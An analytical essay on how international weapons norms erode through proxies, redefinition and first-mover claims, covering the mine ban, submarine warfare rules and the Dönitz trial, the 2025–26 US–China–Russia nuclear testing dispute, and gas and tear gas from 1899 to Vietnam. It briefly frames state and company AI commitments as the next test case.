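# How weapons norms erode through proxies and what that predicts for AI safety commitments

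## What a weapons norm is and how it weakens

A weapons norm is a shared expectation that states ought not to use, make or hand over a particular kind of weapon. Well-known examples cover poison gas, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller explosives. A norm can weaken without any government openly rejecting it. More often, governments arm a partner who breaks it, argue that it doesn't cover what they are doing, or point to a rival who broke it first. Scholars of international relations disagree about how norms weaken and how to tell when one has. Their disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because governments and AI companies have made promises about autonomous weapons, military customers and dangerous models, and most of those promises have weaker legal backing than the ban on poison gas.

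### Norms, treaty rules and pledges

A norm is a shared expectation about what a given kind of actor ought or ought not to do, whether or not it is written into law. Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* starts from two standard definitions close to this one. Both tie the expectation to actors "with a given identity", so people may not expect the same things of a software company as of an army. The word "ought" separates a norm from a habit. Armies no longer issue lances, but this is only a habit, because nobody would call it a violation if one of them started again.

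Antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, show how a norm differs from a treaty rule and from a voluntary pledge. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits using, stockpiling, producing and transferring them. That treaty rule binds only the state parties (the states that have legally joined), but the norm also applies to states that have not joined. *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* (Lesch and Marxsen, 2023) uses the mine ban to show how political scientists and lawyers talk past each other. Political scientists treat the prohibition as a norm and the United States as a challenger of it. Lawyers answer that the United States never joined the treaty, and that customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, does not ban mines either. Both are right, because an American unit that lays a mine violates no general ban that binds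 its government, but its government can still expect other governments to protest.

A voluntary pledge is a promise that its maker writes and can change alone. American administrations have announced limits on their own use of mines while staying outside the mine ban treaty, and their successors have loosened or tightened those limits. Lesch and Marxsen note that many lawyers count some unilateral commitments by states as a source of legal obligation. A policy on a company's website is not a source of international law, but it can still express a norm if anyone besides the company expects the company to keep its word.

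Erosion is a lasting loss of a norm's force, so a single breach is not enough to establish it. It shows in what actors do, how they justify it and how others react. The rule against using force between states, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, is the most instructive case. The lawyer Thomas Franck asked in 1970 who had killed it, and his colleague Louis Henkin replied a year later that reports of its death were greatly exaggerated. As Lesch and Marxsen recount, other writers have repeated Franck's diagnosis after later major interventions, most recently after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Since writers have repeatedly declared the norm dead, it presumably kept some force between those declarations.

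### Three indirect routes

On the partner route, a state supplies, helps or shields someone else who does what the norm forbids. For example, a government that has promised never to lay mines ships several thousand to an ally under invasion. The ally lays them, and the government can truthfully say that its own army has kept the promise.

A state can weaken a norm through redefinition, by narrowing the meaning of the norm's key term until the state's own conduct falls outside it. The norm stays in force but covers less. For example, a defence ministry might announce that a mine that switches itself off after thirty days is not the kind of mine people meant to ban.

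A first-mover claim is the argument that a breach of a norm, or a looser rule, is justified because a rival has already broken or abandoned the norm. For example, a government might say, and may well be right, that its neighbour has laid minefields along the border, and then argue that restraint now helps only the neighbour.

All of this does a state less damage than openly breaking the norm. Stimmer (2025) argues in *Persistence of Alternate Endings* that a state acting on a reading of a norm that others reject loses social standing and some of its reputation for honouring commitments, and may find the action harder to carry out. It therefore has reason to look for a version of the act that others will approve of, or at least not comment on. Stimmer also points out that some audiences matter more than others. A supplier's most important audience will often be the allies who want the shipment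 to go ahead.

The other attraction is that the text does not change, and nobody has to leave a treaty, win a vote or publish a new doctrine. Zoltán Búzás, in *Evading international law* (2017), calls the general pattern evasion, or bad-faith compliance, meaning conduct that an observer would score as compliance but that can have the effect of a violation. "Bad faith" is too harsh for some cases, because a government that sends a contested weapon to a country fighting off an invasion may sincerely believe it is acting rightly, and may be correct about the law. Its sincerity makes little difference to the effect on the norm.

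Another advantage of redefinition is that no one has the authority to settle the dispute. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations before and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the official British inquiry into that war that international law has no supreme court for such questions. Opinions that the invasion was legal therefore coexist with opinions that it was illegal, he said. Stimmer adds that negotiators often need some vagueness to reach agreement at all. That vagueness leaves room for later redefinition.

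Treaty drafters can partly prevent erosion through partners by including an assistance clause, which forbids helping anyone do what the treaty bans. The Mine Ban Treaty has one, but such a clause doesn't bind suppliers who never joined the treaty. A voluntary pledge contains one only if its author thought to include it.

Indirect breaches arguably do less harm than they appear to. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. Lesch and Marxsen similarly argue that violators usually invoke the norm, and so in principle uphold it. For example, a ministry that denies its weapon is a mine concedes that mines are forbidden. Fazal and Gunitsky, however, worry about the same behaviour in *How Norms Die*. They think norms may weaken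 when challengers work "at the edges", committing minor infractions that accumulate until they reach a critical mass. Their example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia justified the seizure by appealing to self-determination, and took only one region of Ukraine, whereas Iraq had tried to annex all of Kuwait in 1990.

These positions are closer than they seem because both make the outcome depend on how others respond. Lesch and Marxsen say that criticism of a breach can leave a norm stronger than before. Fazal and Gunitsky say that challenges at a norm's edges have lasting consequences mainly when its supporters fail to defend it firmly. The first-mover claim is the hardest to classify because governments making it tend to accept the rule ("you broke the rule") and start to abandon it ("so I am no longer bound") at the same time.

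### Three accounts of erosion

In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue from six case studies that a challenge's success depends largely on whether the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. If they are, the result depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its environment is. A precise norm in a changing environment cannot be reinterpreted to fit the change, so the challengers abolish it. A vague norm in a stable environment survives, but the challengers reinterpret it to cover fewer cases. Challengers often try to bargain away a norm that belongs to an international organisation or negotiating system, but where a norm belongs to neither, they stop complying.

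On this account, an exact prohibition is hard to erode gradually and for that reason may break outright, which is uncomfortable for treaty drafters, who generally want precision. Loosely worded norms should instead weaken through redefinition. The account's weak point is its measure of strength, because unless an analyst ranks challengers and defenders before the contest, whoever won will always seem to have been the stronger side.

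*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that what a dispute over a norm is about matters more than who is making the argument. In an application dispute, the parties accept the norm but disagree over whether it covers a particular case, or what it requires there. In a validity dispute, they disagree over whether the norm should bind anyone at all. Application disputes are routine, since no drafter foresees every situation, and they often make a norm clearer. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the ruling junta refused foreign aid, the French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner invoked the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders should step in when a state fails to shield its people from mass atrocities. Other governments rejected his reading, but nobody denied the principle itself. The dispute established that the principle does not extend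 to natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people.

Their contrasting case is whaling. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial hunting, which had stopped by the end of the decade. The first disputes were about how to apply the ban, for instance whether Japan's remaining catch fell under the exemption for scientific research, and Japan worked hard to show that it was keeping the rules. During the 1990s, support for whaling grew in Japan, Norway and Iceland, and several Caribbean and African governments came to reject the ban itself, which they saw as Western environmentalists making dietary decisions for the rest of the world. In 2006 the pro-whaling states passed a resolution against the ban, their first success since the moratorium, but they lacked the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules.

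Yet the whalers hardly killed more whales. Norway and Iceland together took 516 minke whales in 2012. Anyone who watched only the catch would have missed that the norm had lost much of its standing. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting, roughly as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had feared.

They blame two things for the shift. Campaigners had pressed the whaling states with sanctions and direct attacks on ships, which turned a minor industry into a matter of national principle, and no body could settle doubtful cases. The finding about campaigners is hard to reconcile with Fazal and Gunitsky's call for a forceful defence. The effect of pressure may depend on whether its targets feel fairly treated. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) suggests this after comparing four contemporary norms with the older cases of privateering and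 the transatlantic slave trade. It finds that norms stayed robust when challengers disputed their application, provided the dispute did not become permanent, and were likely to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims. In the contemporary cases, perceptions of how fairly international institutions worked drove the shift from disputing a norm's application to disputing its validity. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered, which partly supports Panke and Petersohn.

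The condition about permanence matters because a state that redefines a norm never has to attack its validity. It can dispute one application after another for decades, until nobody can say what would count as a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann recognize this danger but don't say how many years or disputes it would take, and it is hard to see how they could.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) question whether many norms die at all. They re-examine four that other scholars had declared dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the requirement to declare war formally. (Panke and Petersohn had included the submarine norm, a classification still in dispute.) Percy and Sandholtz find that each norm became obsolete, changed in content or was replaced. They give two reasons for the error. Scholars study norms one at a time,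 although each belongs to a larger structure of rules and beliefs that helps it recover. Scholars also treat compliance as the main sign of a norm's strength, although compliance fluctuates, and norms that seemed to be in decline have come back decades later in altered form.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Percy and Sandholtz say a norm dies only when it ceases to exist in any form, and few norms would count as dead by that definition. If a ban on gas shrank until it covered one compound in one kind of war, they could still call the norm modified, though it would no longer protect soldiers from the other compounds. Their thesis is also hard to refute because they count both replacement and modification as survival. Their warning about compliance is better founded. A government that breaks a norm in secret and denies it when caught still acknowledges the norm, while perfect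 compliance may show only that nobody wanted the weapon at the time.

If several powerful states began sending mines to partners at war, Panke and Petersohn would compare the suppliers' strength with that of the ban's defenders, then consider the ban's wording and the security situation. If the ban were precise and security were deteriorating, they would predict that the ban would be abolished rather than narrowed. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would ask whether the suppliers call this war a special case or call the ban a mistake. Percy and Sandholtz would expect the norm to return after the war, perhaps in different terms, and would advise against drawing conclusions from the number of mines shipped.

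### Four tests of erosion

How strong a norm looks depends on what one measures. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that scholars with different concepts of strength have often reached competing conclusions. In later work, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed indicators that Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise as acceptance in treaties and public debate, third parties' reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. A slightly different set suits both weapons norms and AI safety commitments: what the parties do, how they justify it, how others react, and whether the parties formally withdraw.

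Conduct covers whether actors do the forbidden thing more often, or for longer, than they used to. For weapons, it has to include stockpiling, production and transfers as well as use, because a count of a state's own attacks would miss what it does through partners. For the reasons Percy and Sandholtz give, conduct by itself is weak evidence that a norm has weakened.

Justification is what an actor says about its violation of a norm. Denying the violation or pleading for an exception leaves the norm standing. An actor that says the rule was wrong, or should bind nobody, disputes the norm's validity. It is worse for the norm when an actor no longer sees anything to justify. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann place erosion at the point where violations become widespread and people stop describing them as violations.

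The reaction of others means who objects and what they are prepared to do about it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly in March 2022 to condemn the invasion and 5 voted against, and the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its operations. This was a strong but incomplete defence of Article 2(4). Another 35 states abstained and 12 did not vote, and according to Lesch and Marxsen, these states and the five opponents together hold more than half of the world's population. On the partner route, the revealing reaction comes from the supplier's friends, who would normally defend the norm but now have a reason to keep quiet.

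Formal exit is the easiest sign to observe, because a dated document records a state's withdrawal from a treaty or repeal of a policy. A state that follows the treaty's own withdrawal procedure gives up the norm but still respects the law of treaties, and its government will usually stress that it acted lawfully. Pledges seldom have an exit procedure, so a company can leave one by editing a web page.

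The tests can disagree. If conduct worsens but violators still make excuses and others still protest, the norm has a compliance problem. If protests fade and violators begin to argue against the rule itself, the norm is eroding even when conduct has barely changed, as happened with whaling. A state's formal exit shows that it has rejected the norm, but the remaining states may either reaffirm it or leave too.

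### Three kinds of AI commitment

The same tests apply to AI commitments, which fall into three groups. States have made pledges about autonomy in weapons, centred on human control. They word this requirement differently, but it means that people decide on or supervise a weapon's use of force. AI companies have published rules on what armed forces may do with their models. They have also published safety frameworks, policies that tie developing or releasing a model to tests for dangerous capabilities and to safeguards. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more application disputes over duties to do something than over duties to refrain, and supervising a weapon is a duty to do something. Military practice may also create norms before diplomats agree on them. Dal Mastio and Panizza cite research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on how norms for autonomous weapons can emerge from the way armed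 forces develop, test and deploy them, even where those norms contradict more basic commitments. Much of the wording in all three groups is loose, and the technology changes from month to month. Panke and Petersohn make predictions for precise norms in changing surroundings and vague norms in stable ones, but not for vague norms in changing surroundings.

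## Submarines and nuclear tests: claims that the other side moved first

Under the rules of war in 1914, a warship's captain could sink an enemy merchant ship only after signaling it to halt, sending a party aboard to inspect its papers and cargo, and putting its passengers and crew somewhere safe. A ship lost this protection only if it resisted or kept refusing to stop.

The rule was hard for submarines to follow. A cruiser had hundreds of men and could spare a few to sail a captured ship into port, but a German submarine of 1915 had about thirty-five, and no room for prisoners. Following the rule also endangered the crew, because the submarine had to surface to stop a ship. On the surface, a single shell could leave it unable to dive, and the merchant captain could ram it or radio for help. Britain added to the danger by arming merchant ships and sending out decoys with hidden guns.

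### Reprisals for reprisals, 1914–1917

In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, where ships that left the approved routes risked hitting mines. The Admiralty's excuse was that Germany had already used ships flying neutral flags to scatter mines across trade routes. Britain was also blockading Germany with patrols far from German ports, and it expanded the list of goods it would seize until it included food. Neutral governments doubted that the blockade was legal.

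On 4 February 1915, Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. Its submarines would destroy any enemy merchant ship they found there, even if they could not save the people on board, and neutral ships would enter at their own risk. Germany presented this as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. In March, Britain announced that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany, and called that retaliation for the war zone.

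Germany had a serious case for reprisal in 1915. The British blockade stretched the law and hurt civilians, and the German surface fleet could not break it. But many of the people harmed by the reprisal had nothing to do with the blockade. In May 1915, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, more than 120 of them American. After further deaths and American protests, Germany promised in May 1916 to follow the old rule, on condition that the United States made Britain obey the law as well. The United States accepted the promise but rejected the condition.

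That offer was at least consistent with a reprisal, because Germany was trading restraint for restraint, but its next decision was not. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the German naval staff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. On 1 February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Germany blamed the blockade again, but it is hard to see which British concession, short of giving up the war, would have persuaded it to stop.

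### The rule restated, then broken again

After the war the naval powers wrote the rule down again. At Washington in 1922 they adopted the American delegate Elihu Root's proposal to try commanders who broke it, but the treaty containing it never took effect. The London treaty of 1930 kept the rule but left out the trials. The London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined, repeated the 1930 wording. According to Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021), the text bound submarines to the same rules as surface ships. Germany's own pre-war regulations contained the same limits, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*.

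On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning. The submarine's commander had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship, and he was acting against orders. The German government denied that its submarines were involved and accused Britain of sinking the ship itself. The British government correctly blamed a German submarine but wrongly concluded that Germany had already begun an unrestricted campaign. The full story came out only after the war.

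Both sides escalated quickly after that. Britain armed its merchant ships, had them report submarine positions by radio, and on 1 October 1939 announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. Germany lifted its own restrictions one by one. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, told his crews to leave survivors in the water and justified this by claiming that the other side had moved first: "The enemy began the war in order to destroy us, so nothing else matters". In May 1940 Britain announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

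On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Chief of Naval Operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American officers had discussed such a campaign before the war, and the order came too early to be a response to any Japanese campaign against merchant shipping. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, later justified the order by citing the surprise attack, which was a grave breach of international law but did not violate the submarine rule.

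### What the Nuremberg tribunal did to the rule

The tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz in 1945 and 1946, partly for breaking the 1936 Protocol. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent Nimitz written questions, and the answers showed that American submarines had fought much as the German ones had. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes him as arguing that the Americans had acted strictly within the law, and that both campaigns raised the same question of how to interpret the London agreement. This was cleverer than accusing the Americans of the same crime, because if American practice was lawful, the rule had to be narrower than it looked, and Germany might have kept it. The defence also argued, in a speech held by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, that when the naval powers left out Root's proposal in 1930, they conceded that criminal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare.

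The judges accepted part of this. In the judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, they declined to hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had made those ships part of its naval intelligence network and told them to ram submarines. But they ruled that sinking neutral ships on sight inside a war zone broke the Protocol, because the governments that wrote it knew about the war zones of 1914–1918 and made no exception for them. The defence also argued that stopping to rescue survivors had become too dangerous. The judges replied that a commander who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship go.

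The tribunal found these breaches but did not punish them. It wrote that Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed" on them, and PHDN's text gives two reasons, the British order for the Skagerrak and Nimitz's answers. He received ten years on other grounds. A court that accepted a "you too" defence would not have found a violation, so Citizendium goes too far in concluding that this one did. Still, a naval officer reading the judgment in 1946 could reasonably have concluded that he would not go to prison for breaking this rule if the enemy broke it too.

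Panke and Petersohn class the norm as dead or dying, and Percy and Sandholtz answer that states modified it. Conduct in the Second World War strongly supports Panke and Petersohn. Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning, and the Protocol did not protect sailors on Japanese freighters in 1944. Panke and Petersohn's theory also predicts that a precise rule will break when circumstances change, and aircraft and radio had changed submarine warfare a great deal. But it predicts that challengers will abolish such a rule, and governments left the Protocol in place. Modern naval manuals still start from it and then list the merchant ships that lose protection, such as those that carry weapons, sail in convoy or pass on intelligence. That list closely follows the line the judges drew in 1946, which supports Percy and Sandholtz.

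"Modified" is the more accurate word for the law, but the law may give merchant sailors little protection. The American manual also allows attacks on some ships that help sustain the enemy's war effort, and in a long war almost any cargo could do that. No navy has fought a large submarine campaign against merchant shipping since 1945, so nobody knows whether the narrower rule would hold.

### Nuclear testing "on an equal basis"

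Governments are now having a similar argument about nuclear tests, at an earlier stage. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it is not in force because 44 listed states must all ratify it first. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) counts nine that have not, including the United States, China and Russia. For now, those three rely on moratoria, voluntary promises not to test that each made separately in the 1990s. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials presented this as a response to the American failure to ratify, so their claim that the other side moved first had an accurate premise.

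On the night of 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. At first nobody outside the administration could be sure what he meant. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, wrote in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks* that Trump seemed to be referring to Russia's recent tests of delivery systems, because neither Russia nor China had carried out explosive nuclear tests since the 1990s. The current energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests were not nuclear explosions. Trump himself had told CBS, in an interview quoted by RFE/RL, "we're gonna test, because they test and others test."

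The dispute is partly about what counts as a "test". In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A supercritical test does start one, though it may release no more energy than a kilogram or two of TNT. The United States holds itself to "zero yield", which allows only subcritical experiments. Russia and China say they are observing their moratoria, but according to a Hoover Institution analysis, neither has said what it counts as a test. Russia could therefore carry out tiny supercritical tests and still say it had kept its promise. In that case, Russia would be redefining the term, and American officials would be treating the redefinition as a plain breach.

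For years the State Department has reported that some Russian activities failed the zero-yield standard, but it has not published the evidence in a form that outsiders could check. The accusation against China is newer and more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. In the same speech, reproduced in the Conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT and had hidden its testing by "decoupling". The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), which maintains American warheads, explains that a decoupled device goes off inside a large underground chamber, so that much less of the shock reaches distant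 seismometers.

Later that month, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, and that the signal fitted neither an earthquake nor mining. The station belongs to the monitoring network of the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), whose head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. He said it could identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that both events were far below that, and that the data alone could not establish what caused them.

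China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected the charge. He cited an earlier statement from Floyd and said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That doesn't clear China, because the network could not have identified an explosion so small. The American case also has a gap, because the State Department's report of April 2025, almost five years after the event, found no new problems with anyone's testing moratorium. But analysts do revise their judgments, and Yeaw may have seen intelligence that Floyd had not, as the Hoover analysis allows. Even if China is running small tests, their purpose is uncertain. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Michigan Public (2026) that there are both benign and less benign explanations. One benign possibility is that China is checking that its warheads cannot explode by accident.

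It is also unclear whether an "equal" American test would match Russia's alleged supercritical tests or the Chinese event. The Hoover analysis puts the yield of the Russian tests at up to perhaps two kilograms of TNT. Yeaw estimates the Chinese yield at ten tons, or more if China muffled the blast, which is at least five thousand times as large. He has ruled out a return to giant atmospheric explosions, but Space War reported that he told an audience in Washington that "equal basis" presumes "a response to a prior standard", and that people should look to China or Russia for that standard. The United States would then be following a standard it had inferred from its own secret intelligence.

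By early December 2026, the United States had not announced any nuclear explosion. In February, Yeaw gave no date for a test and said Trump would decide, according to Space War. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that by August he was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparations to resume explosive testing. On 30 September, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests. In mid-November, Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Moscow was keeping its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

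The administration's best argument is that a promise that only one side keeps rewards the side that cheats. As a precedent, DiNanno cited the matching voluntary pledges that the American and Soviet presidents made in 1991 to cut short-range nuclear weapons. By his account, the United States kept its pledge while Russia modernised and expanded the forces it had promised to reduce. If China is testing in secret, it can learn things that the United States has agreed not to learn, and an open threat to test may be the only way to make China pay attention.

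Nuclear tests would help the United States less than they would help its rivals. It has carried out 1,030 tests, against 715 for Russia and 45 for China, so a general return to testing would mostly let China catch up. According to the Hoover analysis, no American official has offered a technical reason to test. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, says that even if very small tests were useful, other states might take them as permission for full-scale ones.

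### When nobody can check the accusation in time

An accusation that nobody can check quickly can have the same effect as a proven breach, because the government making it needs to persuade only the people who will approve its response. Its preparations are then visible, as the alleged breach never was, and the rival can cite them as a reason to prepare too. A week after Trump's announcement, President Vladimir Putin held a Security Council meeting on nuclear testing, and he has said that Russia would match any American test. If an inquiry later found that the June 2020 event was an earthquake, both countries would already have acted on the other explanation, much as Britain did after the *Athenia*.

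Decoupling makes this worse, because a weak signal can be taken as evidence that a test was successfully concealed. Once analysts accept that reasoning, very little could count in China's favour. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might have settled the matter in 2020, but only once it is in force. The United States and China are both among the states whose failure to ratify it has kept it from entering into force.

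Other governments have been harder to convince. Before the 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira were certain that the non-aligned states would not criticise China based on American claims. Those states condemned any move towards renewed testing, in words clearly meant for Washington. In a 2025 UN committee vote on the test-ban treaty, only the United States voted against. So the norm against testing still has many defenders, although the non-aligned states had been just as reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification of the test-ban treaty.

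In war, international law has traditionally allowed reprisals on narrow conditions. The enemy must have broken the law, and the state responding must aim to make it comply again. That state should warn first, keep its response in proportion and stop when the enemy stops. Treaties since 1949 have also banned reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and many civilians. The peacetime rules on countermeasures are similar, and a state that takes countermeasures but is wrong about the breach has itself broken the law, even if its belief was sincere.

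By these standards, Germany's war zone of 1915 was a reprisal for a real grievance, but it harmed neutrals who had broken no law. Germany's 1917 campaign was a plan for winning the war, with the blockade as its pretext. The usual sign of a pretext is that the enemy could do nothing to make the response stop. The American order of 1941 is closer to the 1917 campaign, because no change in how Japan treated merchant ships would have ended it.

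The law is looser in the nuclear case, because a government can end a voluntary moratorium without justifying it as a reprisal, although the United States, as a signatory of the test-ban treaty, arguably still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The same questions still help in judging whether the claim is sincere, and they will matter again for AI companies' competitor clauses. The United States has named a date and a place for the alleged Chinese test. It has not said what yield it would match, or exactly what Russia and China would have to do for it to keep its own tests at zero yield.

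Countries could also achieve equality by all keeping to zero yield. In 2023 the head of the NNSA said that the United States was open to letting other countries bring radiation detectors to its subcritical experiments if they allowed the same in return. In October 2026 CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* reported early talks about visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, which China had proposed. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state agency Sputnik, added that the Americans were willing to discuss visits to test sites too, though China still refused any talks that might limit its nuclear build-up. Visits to Lop Nur now would be unlikely to establish what happened there in June 2020, but regular visits would make future accusations easier to check.

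## Gas and tear gas: redefining what counts as a chemical weapon

The nuclear dispute is partly about what counts as a "test". Governments have argued about what counts as a chemical weapon for much longer, and have rewritten the ban several times in response.

Governments first tried to ban gas at the Hague peace conference of 1899, before any army had a usable gas shell. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) prohibited the use of "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or ...". The word "sole" was there to exempt ordinary explosive shells, which also give off some noxious fumes. The declaration applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, and it lapsed as soon as a state that had not accepted it joined either side. The United States did not join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no reason to think gas crueller than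 a torpedo that drowned hundreds of sailors at night.

### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 steel cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine over French and Algerian trenches. Chlorine destroys the lungs. Estimates of the death toll range from under 1,000 to 5,000.

Germany and France had both accepted the 1899 declaration, so defenders of the attack relied on its wording. They argued that a cylinder that stays in the ground while the wind carries the gas is not a projectile. In the preceding months, Germany had tried irritant shells in France and Poland, but these also contained shrapnel or an explosive charge, so spreading gas was not their "sole" object.

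German officials also claimed that the Allies had used gas first. French soldiers had gone to war in August 1914 with some rifle-fired tear gas grenades, which the Paris police had used against armed criminals. In February 1915 the French war ministry issued instructions for using such weapons. Five days before the attack at Ypres, a German communiqué accused the British of firing gas shells nearby, though Britain had none in service.

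The point about cylinders was a sound reading of one sentence but a poor account of what governments had agreed to. The delegates of 1899 wrote about shells because they expected gas to arrive in shells. A separate Hague rule prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons" however an army delivered them, and Germany's defenders had to argue that it covered only things like poisoned wells and blades. The army also had practical reasons for choosing cylinders, since it was short of shells and a cloud could cover a wide front.

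France's earlier use of tear gas grenades was awkward for the Allies, although the grenades had so little effect that few Germans noticed them. The sole purpose of a tear gas grenade is to spread gas, so if "deleterious" meant merely harmful, France had arguably broken the declaration first. That still would not justify the use of chlorine at Ypres, because the deaths there were out of all proportion to the eye irritation the grenades caused.

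Britain replied with its own chlorine cylinders at Loos in September 1915. By mid-1916, French and German guns were firing shells filled with lethal gas and just enough explosive to open them, which the declaration prohibited on any reading. Each side could now justify its use of gas by citing the other's, so neither needed the argument about cylinders. When the United States entered the war in 1917, the declaration arguably stopped binding any of the countries fighting, under its own terms. Gas killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers in the war.

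At Ypres, Germany reinterpreted a very precise norm, contrary to what Panke and Petersohn would predict. The precision made this easier because each exact word ("projectiles", "sole") limited what the ban covered. Their theory better fits the following year, when armies on both sides broke the rule outright.

### From the device to the substance

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all similar liquids, materials or devices, without mentioning projectiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* points out that the Protocol did not ban possession. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first.

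This wording covered the cylinders but left unclear whether "other gases" included tear gas. The English text suggests it did. The equally authentic French text has "similaires", which a lawyer could take to mean only gases similar to the asphyxiating and poisonous ones. In 1930 Britain said it read the ban as covering tear gas, and France agreed. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate to the disarmament talks, objected that governments would hesitate to renounce the wartime use of a gas that their police used on their own citizens. The talks did not resolve the disagreement.

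### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

In March 1965, reporters revealed that South Vietnamese troops were using tear gas and nausea gas, both supplied by the United States. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that this was not gas warfare, because police forces around the world used the same agents. At first, officials defended the gas mainly as humane because, unlike explosives, it could bring everyone out alive when guerrillas were hiding in a tunnel with women and children.

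American forces soon used the gas for other purposes. They blew CS, by then the standard military tear gas, into tunnels and bunkers. They also fired it in shells and dropped it from aircraft, often to drive enemy soldiers out of cover and into the line of fire. By the end of the decade, the Pentagon had bought several thousand tons of CS. Meanwhile, American aircraft had been spraying herbicides, including Agent Orange, over forests that hid enemy forces and crops that might feed them.

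The American legal case was stronger than many critics acknowledged. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so it was bound at most by an unwritten customary rule. Given the French wording and the unresolved exchange of 1930, that rule might well cover only gases that kill or do serious harm. The Protocol did not mention plants, and American farmers used the same kinds of weedkiller as the military. In 1966 an American delegate told the UN General Assembly that no rule could reasonably stop soldiers from using the same gases for humanitarian purposes that governments used on rioters at home.

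The phrase "for humanitarian purposes" was the weak point. Using tear gas to clear a tunnel full of villagers can save their lives, but the American legal argument equally covered using it to drive a soldier out of a bunker and into machine-gun fire, which helps to kill him.

Some opponents worried more about losing a clear line than about tear gas itself. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that "no gas" is a limit enemies can recognise without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Tear gas had come before chlorine in the First World War, and Iraq reportedly used it against Iranian troops before moving on to mustard gas in the 1980s. Vietnam is evidence against the worry, because several years of tear gas use there did not lead either side to use lethal gas.

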